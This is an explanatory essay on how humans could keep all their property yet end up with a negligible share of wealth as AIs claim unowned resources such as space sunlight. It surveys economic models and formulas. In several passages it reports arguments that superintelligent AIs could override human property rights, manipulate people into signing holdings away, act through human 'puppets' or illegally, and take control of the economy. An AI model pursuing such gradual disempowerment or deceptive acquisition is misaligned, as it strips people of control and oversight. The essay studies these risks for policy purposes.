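# Unowned resources and the shrinking human share of wealth

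## Losing ground without losing property

A person's share of wealth can shrink without any loss of property if total wealth grows while their holdings stay the same. Several economists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether this could happen to humanity as a whole. In their scenario, AI systems, or the firms they run, claim resources that nobody owns yet, mostly in space, and use them to create new wealth. Humans keep everything they owned but end up with a very small share of the total.

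Suppose a family has a house and some savings, and each year it spends the interest but not the principal. Together, the house and savings make up one millionth of the country's wealth, the average share in a country of a million households. If the economy and the country's wealth then grow a thousandfold, the family still has its house and its savings still buy what they bought before, but it now owns one billionth of the country's wealth.

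A thousandfold is a great deal of growth. The world economy grew 14-fold over the past 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and at that pace it would need nearly two centuries to grow a thousandfold. Those who take the scenario seriously expect a faster pace once machines can build more machines without human labour. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

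The family's *absolute wealth*, meaning what its holding can buy regardless of what others own, has not changed in the example. An *endowment* is what a person or group owns at the start of the period under discussion, and a *fixed endowment* is one whose real value stays the same while the economy grows. The family's endowment is fixed because it spends its interest. With *reinvestment*, meaning putting the interest back into productive assets, its holding would have grown too, and with a high enough return it would have kept its share of wealth. *Doubling time* is how long the economy, or a stock of capital, takes to double. The economy's thousandfold growth in the example is about ten doublings, which would take about 200 years at the pace of the past 75 years, or ten years if the doubling time fell to one year. A later section gives the formulas for how fast a share falls.

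The *human share* is the fraction of all wealth, including wealth held by AIs, that belongs to humans. One family's share of wealth can shrink without lowering the human share. If other people own the new wealth, the human share is still 100% and the result is ordinary inequality. The human share falls only when AIs hold the new wealth, either in their own names or through firms that no human owns.

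*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, singles out the cheap family home as a kind of capital almost uniquely unsuited to gain from automation. Such a home plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and most of its price usually comes from the building itself or from its nearness to other people. Trammell and Patel say real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Treating the family's endowment as fixed is therefore a simplification, but not a large one for many households.

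### What nobody owns yet

Unowned resources are economically useful things to which nobody yet has legal title. The largest by far is the sunlight that misses Earth, which solar collectors in space could capture without shading anyone's property. Asteroids, moons and the other planets come next, and they hold far more of the materials that are relatively scarce on Earth. Orbits count too, because each satellite or collector takes up a position that another cannot use at the same time.

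On Earth, the high seas and the deep seabed lie outside every country's territory. Forethought suggests that a country or company with a technological lead might build huge solar farms on the high seas. Its right to be there could remain in dispute for years while its physical presence became hard to challenge.

Undiscovered inventions also belong on the list. Whoever makes one can often patent it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an early leader could also shut out latecomers by filing patents en masse. But many factories can use the same invention at once, and its patent eventually expires, whereas an asteroid that one firm has mined out is of no use to others.

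Other stars are also unowned, and MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. But those resources matter less to who gets rich in the coming decades or centuries. *The frontier* here means only the unowned resources that technology has brought within reach or soon will. A *claimant* is a person, firm, state or AI that takes and develops one of these resources.

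The ownership of capital that doesn't exist yet, such as the factories, chips, robots and solar panels of a much larger economy, is largely settled before anyone builds it, unlike the ownership of an asteroid. A factory has to be made out of something, and somebody already owns the steel, the electricity and the machines that go into it. Paul Christiano builds a deliberately naive model on this fact in *Machine intelligence and capital*. In the model, tomorrow's resources come from today's, and by default whoever controls the inputs controls what they produce.

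In Christiano's naive model, a person who owns 1% of everything and reinvests all their income will own 1% forever if everyone else does the same. People who spend part of their income slowly lose share to those who reinvest it all. Christiano thinks the model describes the past poorly, mainly because the most important input has always been people, and owning capital does not give anyone control over the next generation of people. In his illustration, someone with 1% of the world's capital has received only about 0.3% of world output, because most output was paid as wages. If machines did the work, the owner of 1% of the capital would also own about 1% of the workforce, and the model might be much more accurate.

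Suppose a firm uses up machines and fuel worth 100 to bring home an unclaimed asteroid whose metal is worth 1,000. The firm keeps all the metal, and 900 of its new wealth came from no previous owner. A family with shares in the firm gains, while one without shares keeps all its property but owns a smaller share of total wealth. Rivals racing for the same asteroid might use up much of the 900 trying to get there first, so the gain may be less lopsided. If humans owned every input, they would own every new factory by default under the inputs rule. But unowned resources have no existing owners for the rule to apply to, so the gains go to whoever has the machines to reach them.

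### The size of the unowned part

Energy gives the clearest physical measure, because mining, manufacturing and computing all run on it. The International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2015) sets the standard value for the Sun's total output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance, this amounts to 1,361 watts on each square metre facing the Sun. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc 6,378 kilometres in radius, so it receives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology gives nearly the same figure, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, in *The Solar Constant*.

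Humanity uses very little even of this. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, so 600 exajoules a year is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

| | Power in watts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |

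(Readers who look up Forethought's essay will find Earth's part given as "around two-billionths" of the Sun's output. That is more than four times too high; one two-billionth is about right.)

Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 times to match the Sun's total output. Energy demand rose six-fold over the past 75 years, doubling roughly every 29 years. At that rate, the 44 doublings would take close to 1,300 years. Capturing most of the Sun's output would require something like a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. How quickly anyone could build one is among the main points in dispute.

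Earth's surface could hold only the early part of such growth. Forethought estimates that solar collectors covering less than 2% of the oceans could multiply human energy use a hundredfold. Much beyond that, heat becomes the problem, because nearly all the power people use on Earth ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees Celsius. An economy that kept multiplying its energy use would have to put most of its industry off Earth, where there are no existing owners to buy from.

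These figures measure energy, not wealth. Sunlight near Mercury is worth nothing until a machine can capture it and somebody has a use for the energy, and nobody knows what price it would fetch then. If people or AIs came to care mostly about things found only on Earth, a billion times more energy would not necessarily mean a billion times more wealth. But the figures do show how much room an economy has to grow without using anything that a human now owns.

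MacAskill and Moorhouse draw the same conclusion about rivalry among countries and firms. A country or firm that took the resources of space first could come to dominate the others without military action and without making them poorer in absolute terms. Their historical parallel is Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. The parallel is loose, because people already lived in Siberia and Central Asia and Russia took the land from them. Nobody lives on the asteroids, so space is a much purer case of growth without theft than any earlier frontier on land. The argument applies to AIs only if they can own what they claim, since an AI working for a human-owned firm would add to the human share.

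### The assumption that property holds

Everything that follows assumes that AIs do not seize what people own or cheat them out of it, and that title deeds, bank balances and shares remain valid for as long as their owners want to keep them. The assumption does not cover who gets resources that nobody owns yet.

Guive Assadi makes a serious argument that AIs would behave this way out of self-interest. *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs own property so that they would have something to lose if the system broke down. If a group of AIs robbed humans, every other AI would see that robbery had become normal and would have to wonder whether it was next. The robbers would also find less to buy, because the threat would stop others from working and investing. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi extends the argument to killing, saying that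 AIs which had come to rely on the property system would not want to wreck it by stealing or killing.

Simon Lermen rejects the assumption in the essay "On Owning Galaxies". Lermen argues that property rights rest on force, and that a superintelligent AI would have more force than any state that now upholds them. Several such AIs might respect one another's property but not that of humans, and an AI that kept to the letter of the law could get people to sign everything away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, asks why anyone should expect property rights to last indefinitely on the scale of galaxies, and Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* finds it odd to imagine so capable an AI still bound by the property law of 2025. They may well be right. If they are, humans will own whatever the AIs choose to leave them, and economists have little to work out. But proposals like Assadi's are meant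 to guarantee against theft, so it is still useful to know how much such a guarantee would help humans if it held. An AI that fears being robbed next has a reason to leave a human's house alone, but that fear gives it no reason to leave an unowned asteroid alone.

People who grant the assumption still reach different conclusions. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects the human share to shrink towards zero even if humans start out owning all the capital and everything stays peaceful, much as new industrial fortunes overtook those of the landed aristocracy. Others hold that human owners can keep pace if they own shares in the firms that grow and reinvest what they earn. Christiano's model already contains the basic logic of this view. A third view is that a tiny share would be plenty. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape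 Permanent Moon Ownership* jokes that the worst case, in a future where a few oligarchs own nearly everything, is to be given a terraformed moon in one of their galaxies. Millidge also thinks it possible that almost everyone will live far more richly than people do today while the human share dwindles, so people can agree that the share will vanish and disagree only about how much that matters.

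## The case that humans become negligible with no theft

The argument that humans could keep all their property and still end up with a negligible share of wealth rests on four premises.

1. Most of the resources that an economy could use have no owner.
2. Title to an unowned resource goes to whoever first reaches it and develops it.
3. AIs, or the few people who control them, will be better at this than everyone else.
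4. The wealth that comes from these resources will dwarf all the wealth that exists today.

Everyone else's share of wealth then falls towards zero, while every deed and bank balance stays good.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose humans own all existing wealth. Count that wealth as 1, and let N be the new wealth, of which humans win a fraction s. The human share is then

(1 + sN) / (1 + N)

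and as N grows, the share approaches s, not zero. If humans win a tenth of the new wealth, they end up with about a tenth of everything, whether the economy grows a thousandfold or a millionfold. For the human share to vanish, AIs would have to shut humans out entirely, or the human fraction of new wealth would have to keep shrinking from one round of growth to the next. A lasting difference in growth rates would have that effect, because whoever grows faster has more machines with which to make the next claim.

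The premises also do not specify who owns the AIs. Since an AI's winnings may belong to human shareholders, the argument needs a further premise, either that AIs own what they win or that very few humans own the AIs. Only the first lowers the human share of wealth.

### Why fortunes fade, and why machines might stop it

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, begins by observing that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world of today. If Christiano's naive model held, patient investors would have owned nearly everything long ago. People have prevented this, partly because most income goes to them as wages. In addition, an owner's successors want different things from the owner, governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, and owners die and leave their money to managers whose aims are never quite the same.

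Machines could change all of this. Their owners could probably choose their aims, and would collect what their labour earned. A machine could manage a fortune by its founder's wishes indefinitely, with copies to take over if it broke. Christiano also expects less redistribution, because if most members of a society are machines that argue as persuasively as people and seem as sympathetic, they may well win political representation. Someone whose aims 1% of the machines shared would then have about 1% of the votes as well as 1% of the wealth, and politics would not particularly tend to shrink that share.

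In such a world, spenders would steadily lose ground until the most patient owners held nearly everything. Those owners need not be AIs, since a human who reinvested through obedient machines would keep pace indefinitely. Christiano separately worries that the arrival of machine intelligence might first move a large part of all influence to machines with alien values, and that the new stability would then keep it there. Christiano considers the whole argument plausible but far from certain.

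Beren Millidge draws a much bleaker conclusion from the fate of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and ran the politics of almost every society, so they were in the best position to buy the factories and railways. Within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, in many countries without any violence.

In Millidge's explanation, landlords could charge farmers nearly everything they produced beyond subsistence, because a field's yield was well known and farmers had nowhere else to go. But landlords didn't know how much a factory would earn on a given site, and they competed for tenants, so an industrialist could pay the going rent and keep the rest. Many industrialists began with a small loan and a single mill or mine and paid for the next one out of profits, which left little for outside investors to buy. An AI that understood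 a new industry better than its human lenders did could likewise keep what it earned beyond what it owed them, and build up capital of its own.

Small leaks of this kind add up. Suppose human owners capture 99% of the value in each round of investment and AIs keep the remaining 1%, which they invest for themselves. After 69 rounds the AIs own half of everything, and after about 230 rounds humans own a tenth. Millidge thinks established owners today capture less than half of new value. If they captured half in each round, they would own about a thousandth after ten rounds.

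Christiano had also considered leaks, and thought they would cancel out. If gains escape their owners and go to whoever is nearby, then being nearby is profitable, and someone with 1% of the world's machines can own 1% of the machines positioned to collect them. The disagreement is about whether the AI that collects the windfall has an owner. Industrialists kept their profits because they were free people who worked for themselves. In a world of obedient AIs, the profits would go to the AIs' owners, much as dukes would have profited from the industrial revolution if every mill manager had worked for one.

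Even if many AIs are independent, the human share becomes negligible only if wealth leaks mostly from humans to AIs. If taxes, gifts or bad bargains move 1% of human holdings to AIs in each round and 0.1% of AI holdings to humans, the human share stops falling at about 9%. Millidge expects some of the AIs' surplus to trickle back to humans, which would make it hard for leaks alone to bring the human share to exactly zero.

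### Three ways to lose ground

Claims on unowned resources are only one way the human share of wealth could fall. AIs could also build capital on Earth more profitably than humans do, or save more.

A single successful claim to unowned resources can greatly reduce the human share of wealth, even if nothing is taken from anyone. Suppose humans own wealth of 1,000 and an AI owns a space company worth 1. The company puts solar collectors into orbit near Mercury, where nobody has been before, and the collectors and the right to keep them there come to be worth 9,000. Humans still have their 1,000, but their share has dropped from 99.9% to 10%.

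In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could pull ahead of the others by claiming unowned resources in space. A country that took the whole solar system would control more than 99.9% of all resources, but Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. If every country claims in proportion to its size, the leader's share stays at 60%.

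Claiming unowned resources makes a technological lead permanent. In Davidson's example, a country that is far ahead in technology has 90% of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do and stops growing, and the others catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system while it is ahead, the others can copy all its inventions and still have only a tenth of the resources to use them on.

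With humans and AIs in place of countries, proportional claiming would protect humans if it happened early. If humans owned 95% of productive capital when large-scale claiming began, they would get 95% of the frontier. If claiming began only after AIs owned 95%, humans would get 5% and could not make up the difference later. Under proportional claiming, humans would therefore become negligible only if their share fell for some other reason before the frontier opened. Claims alone could push the human share towards zero only if a small early lead secured most of the frontier, a case covered in a later section.

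Davidson's argument carries over to AIs in one important respect. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that inequality among a country's own people is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AIs receive the rest of the income. But AIs begin with nothing, unlike a leading country, which already has a large economy. Countries also have governments that can foresee a rival's plan and try to stop it, while humanity as a whole has no such government. And a country that falls behind has to copy its rival's technology, whereas a human-owned firm can use AIs from the start.

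Newly built capital can shrink the human share of wealth even without a frontier of unowned resources. Suppose a human-owned firm and an AI-owned firm each have 100 to invest, and both pay the full market price for steel, electricity and machines. The AI's firm turns every 100 it spends into a plant worth 120, while the human firm's plant is worth only 105. After 20 rounds of reinvesting, the AI's firm is worth about 3,800 and the human firm 265, so the human share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 6%.

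Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AIs respect human property and both sides accumulate capital, but the human part gradually becomes a vanishing fraction of the total. Yet in their model, once AI can do all essential thinking, machines become the bottleneck and nearly all income goes to their owners, which should benefit any human who owns machines. The human part shrinks because Growiec and colleagues picture human-owned capital staying in a slow economy that runs on human minds. If people could rent their machines to the fast economy or buy shares in it, their capital could grow just as quickly. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave markets and people's preferences open, so the vanishing human part is an expectation, not a result of their equations.

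Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists the lawful ways AIs could gain control of resources: owning some to begin with, being more productive, or being more patient. Patience alone is enough, as Christiano's model already implies. Suppose a woman and an AI each put 100 into the same fund, which returns 5% a year. She lives on her 5 a year, while the AI has no living expenses and reinvests its 5. After 50 years she still has 100 and the AI has about 1,150, so she owns 8% of their combined wealth. If she had spent only a fifth of her income each year, her wealth would have grown about sevenfold, but her share would still have fallen from half to 38%.

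People could close this last channel by saving more, without any change in the law. But saving more would not help much against an AI that earns four times their return, unless they could buy into its firm. If AIs can claim unowned resources, humans can keep up only by claiming some too or by changing the rules on who may claim them.

### Facts, forecasts and rules

Of the four premises, only the one about unowned resources comes close to being a physical fact, since almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth. How much of that energy an economy could use is a forecast. Davidson estimates that harnessing all of it could multiply economic output about a billionfold, but only if raw materials don't run short first. Whether the energy has an owner is a legal matter, and governments could agree on one.

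The premise that AIs will be better at claiming and developing resources is a forecast, and it depends on whether AI-owned firms will outperform human-owned firms when both use AI. AIs might well run a mine better than people can, but a human-owned mining company could also put AIs in charge of its mines. AI-owned firms might still do better if human owners slow their firms down by insisting on checking decisions, or if they can't tell a good AI manager from a bad one. Millidge expects human investors to understand very little of what AI-run companies are doing. But Millidge also sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AIs when obedient ones would be more useful, and expects independent ones to come from mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. If that is right, independent AIs would start out as a small part of the economy and would need an advantage over obedient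 ones to become most of it.

Whether new wealth will dwarf old wealth depends on prices as well as quantities. A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, a proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts, asked whether capable AIs would soon own everything. The reply cited manufacturing in the 20th century. Factories became far more productive, but manufacturing's share of the economy fell because its products became cheap while the work that machines couldn't do did not. Energy and metals from space could become cheap too. That would favour humans only if they owned or made the things that stayed scarce. Land matters most here, and a later section discusses it.

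The argument assumes that the first developer of a resource gets title to it, a rule governments have so far adopted only in part. A 2015 United States law gives American businesses the right to extract resources in space, and several other governments have adopted similar laws, according to the Stimson Center. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) supports such rights on the grounds that people invest when they can count on keeping the gains. That is a sensible reason to reward whoever builds a mine, and it would apply equally to an AI that invested its own money.

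Allocating resources differently at first wouldn't necessarily change the result. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them, so those who are already rich buy up the galaxies. The essay compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where the state gave ordinary people shares in its companies, most people sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes banning the sale of claims, along with thousand-year leases and other workarounds. Without such a ban, AIs could buy from willing humans what the law had stopped them from claiming, and the human share would end up about the same as if the AIs had claimed the resources themselves, though the sellers would have been paid.

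Whether AI can own property also depends on the law, and legislators are discussing it now. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes a proposal from Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the firm Norm Ai for a new kind of company run day to day by an AI agent. The company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name, but it would have a single human or corporate member, so the AI would not own itself. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The state was still considering the law in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that legal personhood for AI would be disastrous and recommend that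 natural persons keep control.

A ban on AI ownership might not stop AIs from gaining control of the economy. Growiec and colleagues mention AIs that work through human "puppets", AIs that operate illegally, and managers who voluntarily hand over authority under competitive pressure. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an investment fund with no humans in it, which could beat Wall Street partly because no managers would be skimming money from it. The fund would still owe its customers their money, so the human share of wealth would fall only if the fund began to keep the profits and nobody had the standing, or knew enough, to ask for them back. Humans could lose control of most of the economy well before they lost ownership of it, and the human share would not reflect that loss of control.

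### AI owners, or very few human ones

If AIs remain property, most people's share of wealth can still become negligible, but only if a small group of humans owns most of it. American wealth is already far more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues cite 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

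The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes how such a gap might widen and then stop changing. While the technology is arriving, stock in AI companies could rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else. Once AIs do all the work, including founding companies and choosing investments, everyone's capital earns the same return and nobody can overtake anybody else. People who had owned no AI stock would then have a much smaller share of wealth than they do today, and that share would stay fixed as long as they reinvested as much as everyone else.

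In an extreme version that Davidson considers, a single company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can double itself every month. After nine months it would own $512 trillion of machinery, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, but more plausible than it sounds. The scenario doesn't require the company to claim asteroids or AIs to own anything, and the human share of wealth would still be 100% if the company's shareholders were human.

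The outcome with AI owners looks almost like the reverse. Growiec and colleagues suggest that inequality among humans might fall after an initial rise, because the human economy would continue at its old pace while the AI economy boomed alongside it. Humans as a whole would meanwhile become less important. If humans own the AIs, they favour taxing capital and sharing out the proceeds, or giving everyone a stake in it that they can't sell. But sharing out human-owned capital wouldn't change the human share if the growing firms had no human owners.

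## How fast a fixed holding loses relative value

How fast a holding's share of total wealth falls depends on how fast the holding grows and how fast other wealth grows. The holding may not grow at all, or it may grow more slowly than other wealth. Its owner may earn the same return as everyone else but spend part of it, or may win part of each new claim on unowned resources. Except where a source is named, the results come from applying simple algebra to assumed growth rates. A later section discusses which growth rate to expect.

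### A holding that stays the same size

Write W₀ for total wealth at the start and W for total wealth at some later time. The share of a fixed endowment is then

share = starting share × W₀ / W

so each doubling of total wealth halves it. Seven doublings cut it to 1/128 of its starting value. It takes 6.64 doublings to fall from 100% to 1%, because 2 multiplied by itself 6.64 times is 100.

Suppose humans own everything at first, live on the whole of their income from then on, and leave all the new wealth to AIs.

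| Growth of total wealth | Doubling time | Human share falls to 1% after | Human share falls to one millionth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 156 years | 467 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 18 years | 53 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 6.6 months | 20 months |

The 3% row assumes slightly slower growth than the world has had over the past 75 years. The Energy Institute reports that output grew 14-fold in that time, which is equivalent to 3.6% a year. If the world's wealth kept pace with its output, a family that has lived off a fixed fortune since the early 1950s now has a fourteenth of its original share. At any steady growth rate, the share of a fixed holding eventually falls below any given level, and faster growth makes this happen sooner.

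### A holding that grows more slowly than the rest

Most human holdings would grow at least a little. Let H be human wealth and A the wealth that AIs hold, and suppose A grows faster than H by a constant gap d. Their ratio is then

H / A = (H₀ / A₀) × e^(−d × t)

where t is the time in years and e is about 2.718, the number that appears when growth compounds continuously. The ratio halves every 0.69/d years. With a gap of two percentage points (d = 0.02) that is 35 years, whether humans earn 5% and AIs 7%, or humans 50% and AIs 52%.

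The human share of wealth equals the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. If humans start with 99% of all wealth and the gap is two percentage points, their share falls to 93% after one century, 64% after two, 20% after three, and 1% after about 460 years. The early figures would look reassuring, even though the same process continues throughout. By contrast, a fixed holding that starts at 100% of the total falls to 50% the first time the total doubles.

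Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect rich investors to earn higher returns than poor ones. Some investments have fixed costs, such as the cost of investigating a firm, that only large investors can spread over enough money. Many of the fastest-growing firms are also closed to public investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. AI might narrow the gap by making firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it will vanish. They are comparing rich and poor humans, but an AI-owned firm that sold no shares to outsiders would open the same kind of gap between AIs and humans.

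Investors can also fall behind others by being too cautious. Suppose an investment either triples the money put into it each year or loses all of it, with even odds. An investor who keeps a quarter of her wealth in it, and the rest in cash, has 1.5 times her wealth after a good year and 0.75 times after a bad one. One year of each leaves her with 1.125 times what she started with, a gain of about 6% a year. If she keeps only a twentieth in it, she gains about 2% a year. If she keeps half in it, her wealth doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one, so she gains nothing over the two years.

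The quarter comes from the *Kelly rule*, a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who invest roughly by this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. In the example, the cautious investor's wealth halves relative to the Kelly investor's about every 19 years. Many people prefer a safe income to a risky fortune, and they would lose share to AIs that had no such preference.

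### Owners who earn the same return but spend part of it

Now suppose humans and AIs put their money into the same fund and earn the same return r. At the end of each year, after collecting the return, humans spend 4% of their wealth and AIs spend nothing. The return multiplies both sides by the same amount, so it cancels out of the ratio, and the spending multiplies the ratio by 0.96. After 17 years the ratio has halved. For any spending rate c, it falls as

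e^(−c × t)

whatever the growth rate. If AIs spend as well, c is the difference between the two spending rates. Trammell and Patel mention a legal minimum on spending as one way for a state to stop heavy savers from outgrowing everyone else. If AI owners had to spend 4% of their wealth a year, they would gain nothing on the humans in this example.

American charitable foundations must already spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Every 13 or 14 years, a foundation that spent 5% a year would lose half its size relative to one that spent nothing, whatever the interest rate. Trammell and Patel expect the minimum to become almost meaningless once interest rates are many times higher, but that is true only of the foundation's own growth, which would hardly slow.

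Someone with modest wants may keep spending the same amount as their wealth grows, rather than a fixed fraction of it. Suppose a family has 100 units of wealth, earns 5% a year and spends a fixed 4 units a year. The interest on 80 units covers that spending forever, so the other 20 can grow at the full 5%. In the long run, the family has about 20% of what it would have had if it had spent nothing.

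The same reasoning works for any amount of spending C, any starting wealth H₀ and any return r that covers the spending. The fund has to hold C/r, so in the long run the family keeps

1 − C / (r × H₀)

of the share it would otherwise have had. At a return of 100%, a fund of 4 is enough to pay out 4 a year, and the family keeps 96%. At a return of 4% the fund takes up the whole 100, which makes the family's holding a fixed endowment. Below 4% the family eventually runs out of money.

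The formula gives a single family's share directly, because one family's spending hardly affects the total. For humanity as a whole, it applies to the ratio of human to AI wealth. If humans start with 99% of wealth and spend 4% of their initial wealth every year at a 5% return, the ratio falls from 99 to about 20 and the human share settles at 95%. If they start with half, their share settles at 17%, or at 49% if the return is 100%.

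Fast growth therefore quickly erodes the relative value of a fixed holding but helps a thrifty shareholder. The fixed holding's share of wealth halves each time the economy doubles, and the economy doubles more often when it grows faster. The shareholder's wealth doubles along with the economy except for what is spent, and spending becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of income. At a return of 100%, a family with wealth of 100 earns 100 in the first year and spends 4.

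All this depends on the family earning the high return. If the economy doubles every year while the family's savings earn 5% in a bank, the family's share falls to 0.16% of its starting value in ten years, even if it spends nothing.

This result also depends on the family's spending staying fixed while its income grows rapidly. Suppose the family instead spends 80% of its income each year, which at a 5% return also comes to 4 in the first year. The table shows how much wealth the family has after 50 years under each spending habit, as a percentage of what an owner who spent nothing would have.

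| Spending each year | Return of 5% | Return of 30% | Return of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, whatever happens | 27% | 87% | 96% |
| 4% of wealth | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 80% of income | 14% | 0.004% | less than 1 part in 100 billion |

At a 5% return the three habits look much alike, and few families would notice which one they had. But at a 100% return, a family's eventual wealth depends almost entirely on its habit. Even so, a family that spends 80% of its income at that return would feel rich, since it reinvests the remaining 20% and its wealth grows 9,100-fold over the 50 years.

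By this arithmetic, an owner who spends half a fortune in one year will always have half the share they would otherwise have had, because the half they spent would have grown at the same rate as the half they kept. Today people can rebuild their wealth from wages, but Trammell and Patel point out that once almost all income comes from capital, neither the spender nor the heirs could really recover.

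### Why the most patient end up with nearly everything

Economists have known a more general version of the spending result for almost a century. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey imagined families that live forever and differ in how heavily they discount the future, meaning how much less they value an enjoyment for each year they must wait for it. At some income, which Ramsey called bliss, a family could not be any happier, and below some lower income it could not survive.

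If the interest rate is above a family's discount rate, the return on saving more than compensates it for waiting. Such a thrifty family saves, and its spending rises over the years until it reaches bliss. If the interest rate is below its discount rate, the family is improvident. It spends its capital and then borrows, until eventually it has only enough to stay alive.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved without the bliss point that the most patient households end up owning all the capital. They keep saving as long as the interest rate exceeds their discount rate. Their saving makes capital more plentiful, which lowers the interest rate until it equals their discount rate. All other households find that rate too low to justify saving, so they spend down their capital and live on wages.

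The theorem holds only if households live forever or have heirs who share their preferences exactly, and nobody redistributes the capital. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. They start work with nothing, save for old age and spend it all before they die, so even fairly impatient people hold some capital at any given time. A human population is probably a mixture of the two kinds. AIs that never die and keep the same aims would be much closer to the theorem's immortal households.

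The result can also weaken when new people with no wealth keep entering the economy, as in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025). In that model, where capital and labour can substitute for each other, the most patient may still end up with everything, but in another kind of equilibrium less patient people keep some capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. These remedies may not all work under full automation, since a tax on wages would do little if there were no wages.

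Full automation would also change the theorem's outcome in a way that matters for human welfare. In Becker's economy, the interest rate falls as capital accumulates because each new machine needs workers, whose number is limited. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit disappears once machines can do the work. If the interest rate stays at 30%, above almost anyone's discount rate, even fairly impatient people keep saving and getting richer. They still lose share to more patient people, but they don't sink to subsistence, as Ramsey's improvident families do, because the interest rate never falls low enough to make them run down their capital.

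Ramsey's equations also show how slowly mild impatience reduces someone's relative wealth. As an illustration, he used a discount rate at which an enjoyment is worth half as much if it comes a century later. Suppose a human discounts at that rate and an AI doesn't discount at all, and that for each of them, doubling spending makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much (a fairly common assumption about people). If both live off capital alone and earn the same return, the human's wealth halves relative to the AI's about every 200 years, whatever the return is. That is much slower than the decline from spending 4% of one's wealth every year.

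### Humans who win part of each new claim

So far humans have gained new wealth only through returns on what they already had. If they also win some of the frontier, their share need not fall to zero. The previous section gave the formula for humans who begin with everything. More generally, let h be their starting share and q the fraction of all new wealth that goes to them, counting both the new claims and whatever anyone builds from them. Then

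share = q + (h − q) × W₀ / W

Each time total wealth doubles, the gap between the human share and q halves. A fixed endowment is the case where q is zero. The table uses a q of 10% and compares humans who start with all the wealth to humans who start with almost none.

| Doublings of total wealth | Starting share of 100% | Starting share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 8.9% |
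| 7 | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.0% |

After ten doublings of total wealth, the starting shares hardly matter. If wealth doubled every year, then within a decade the division of previously unowned resources would matter more than who had owned what on Earth.

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, q corresponds to the fraction of a country's physical capital that outsiders do not own. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of that capital, so a population that kept 10% of the capital would end up with about 10% of all income, however much had come from wages at the start. The model takes this fraction as given, just as the formula above takes q as given, so neither explains how humans would keep their 10%.

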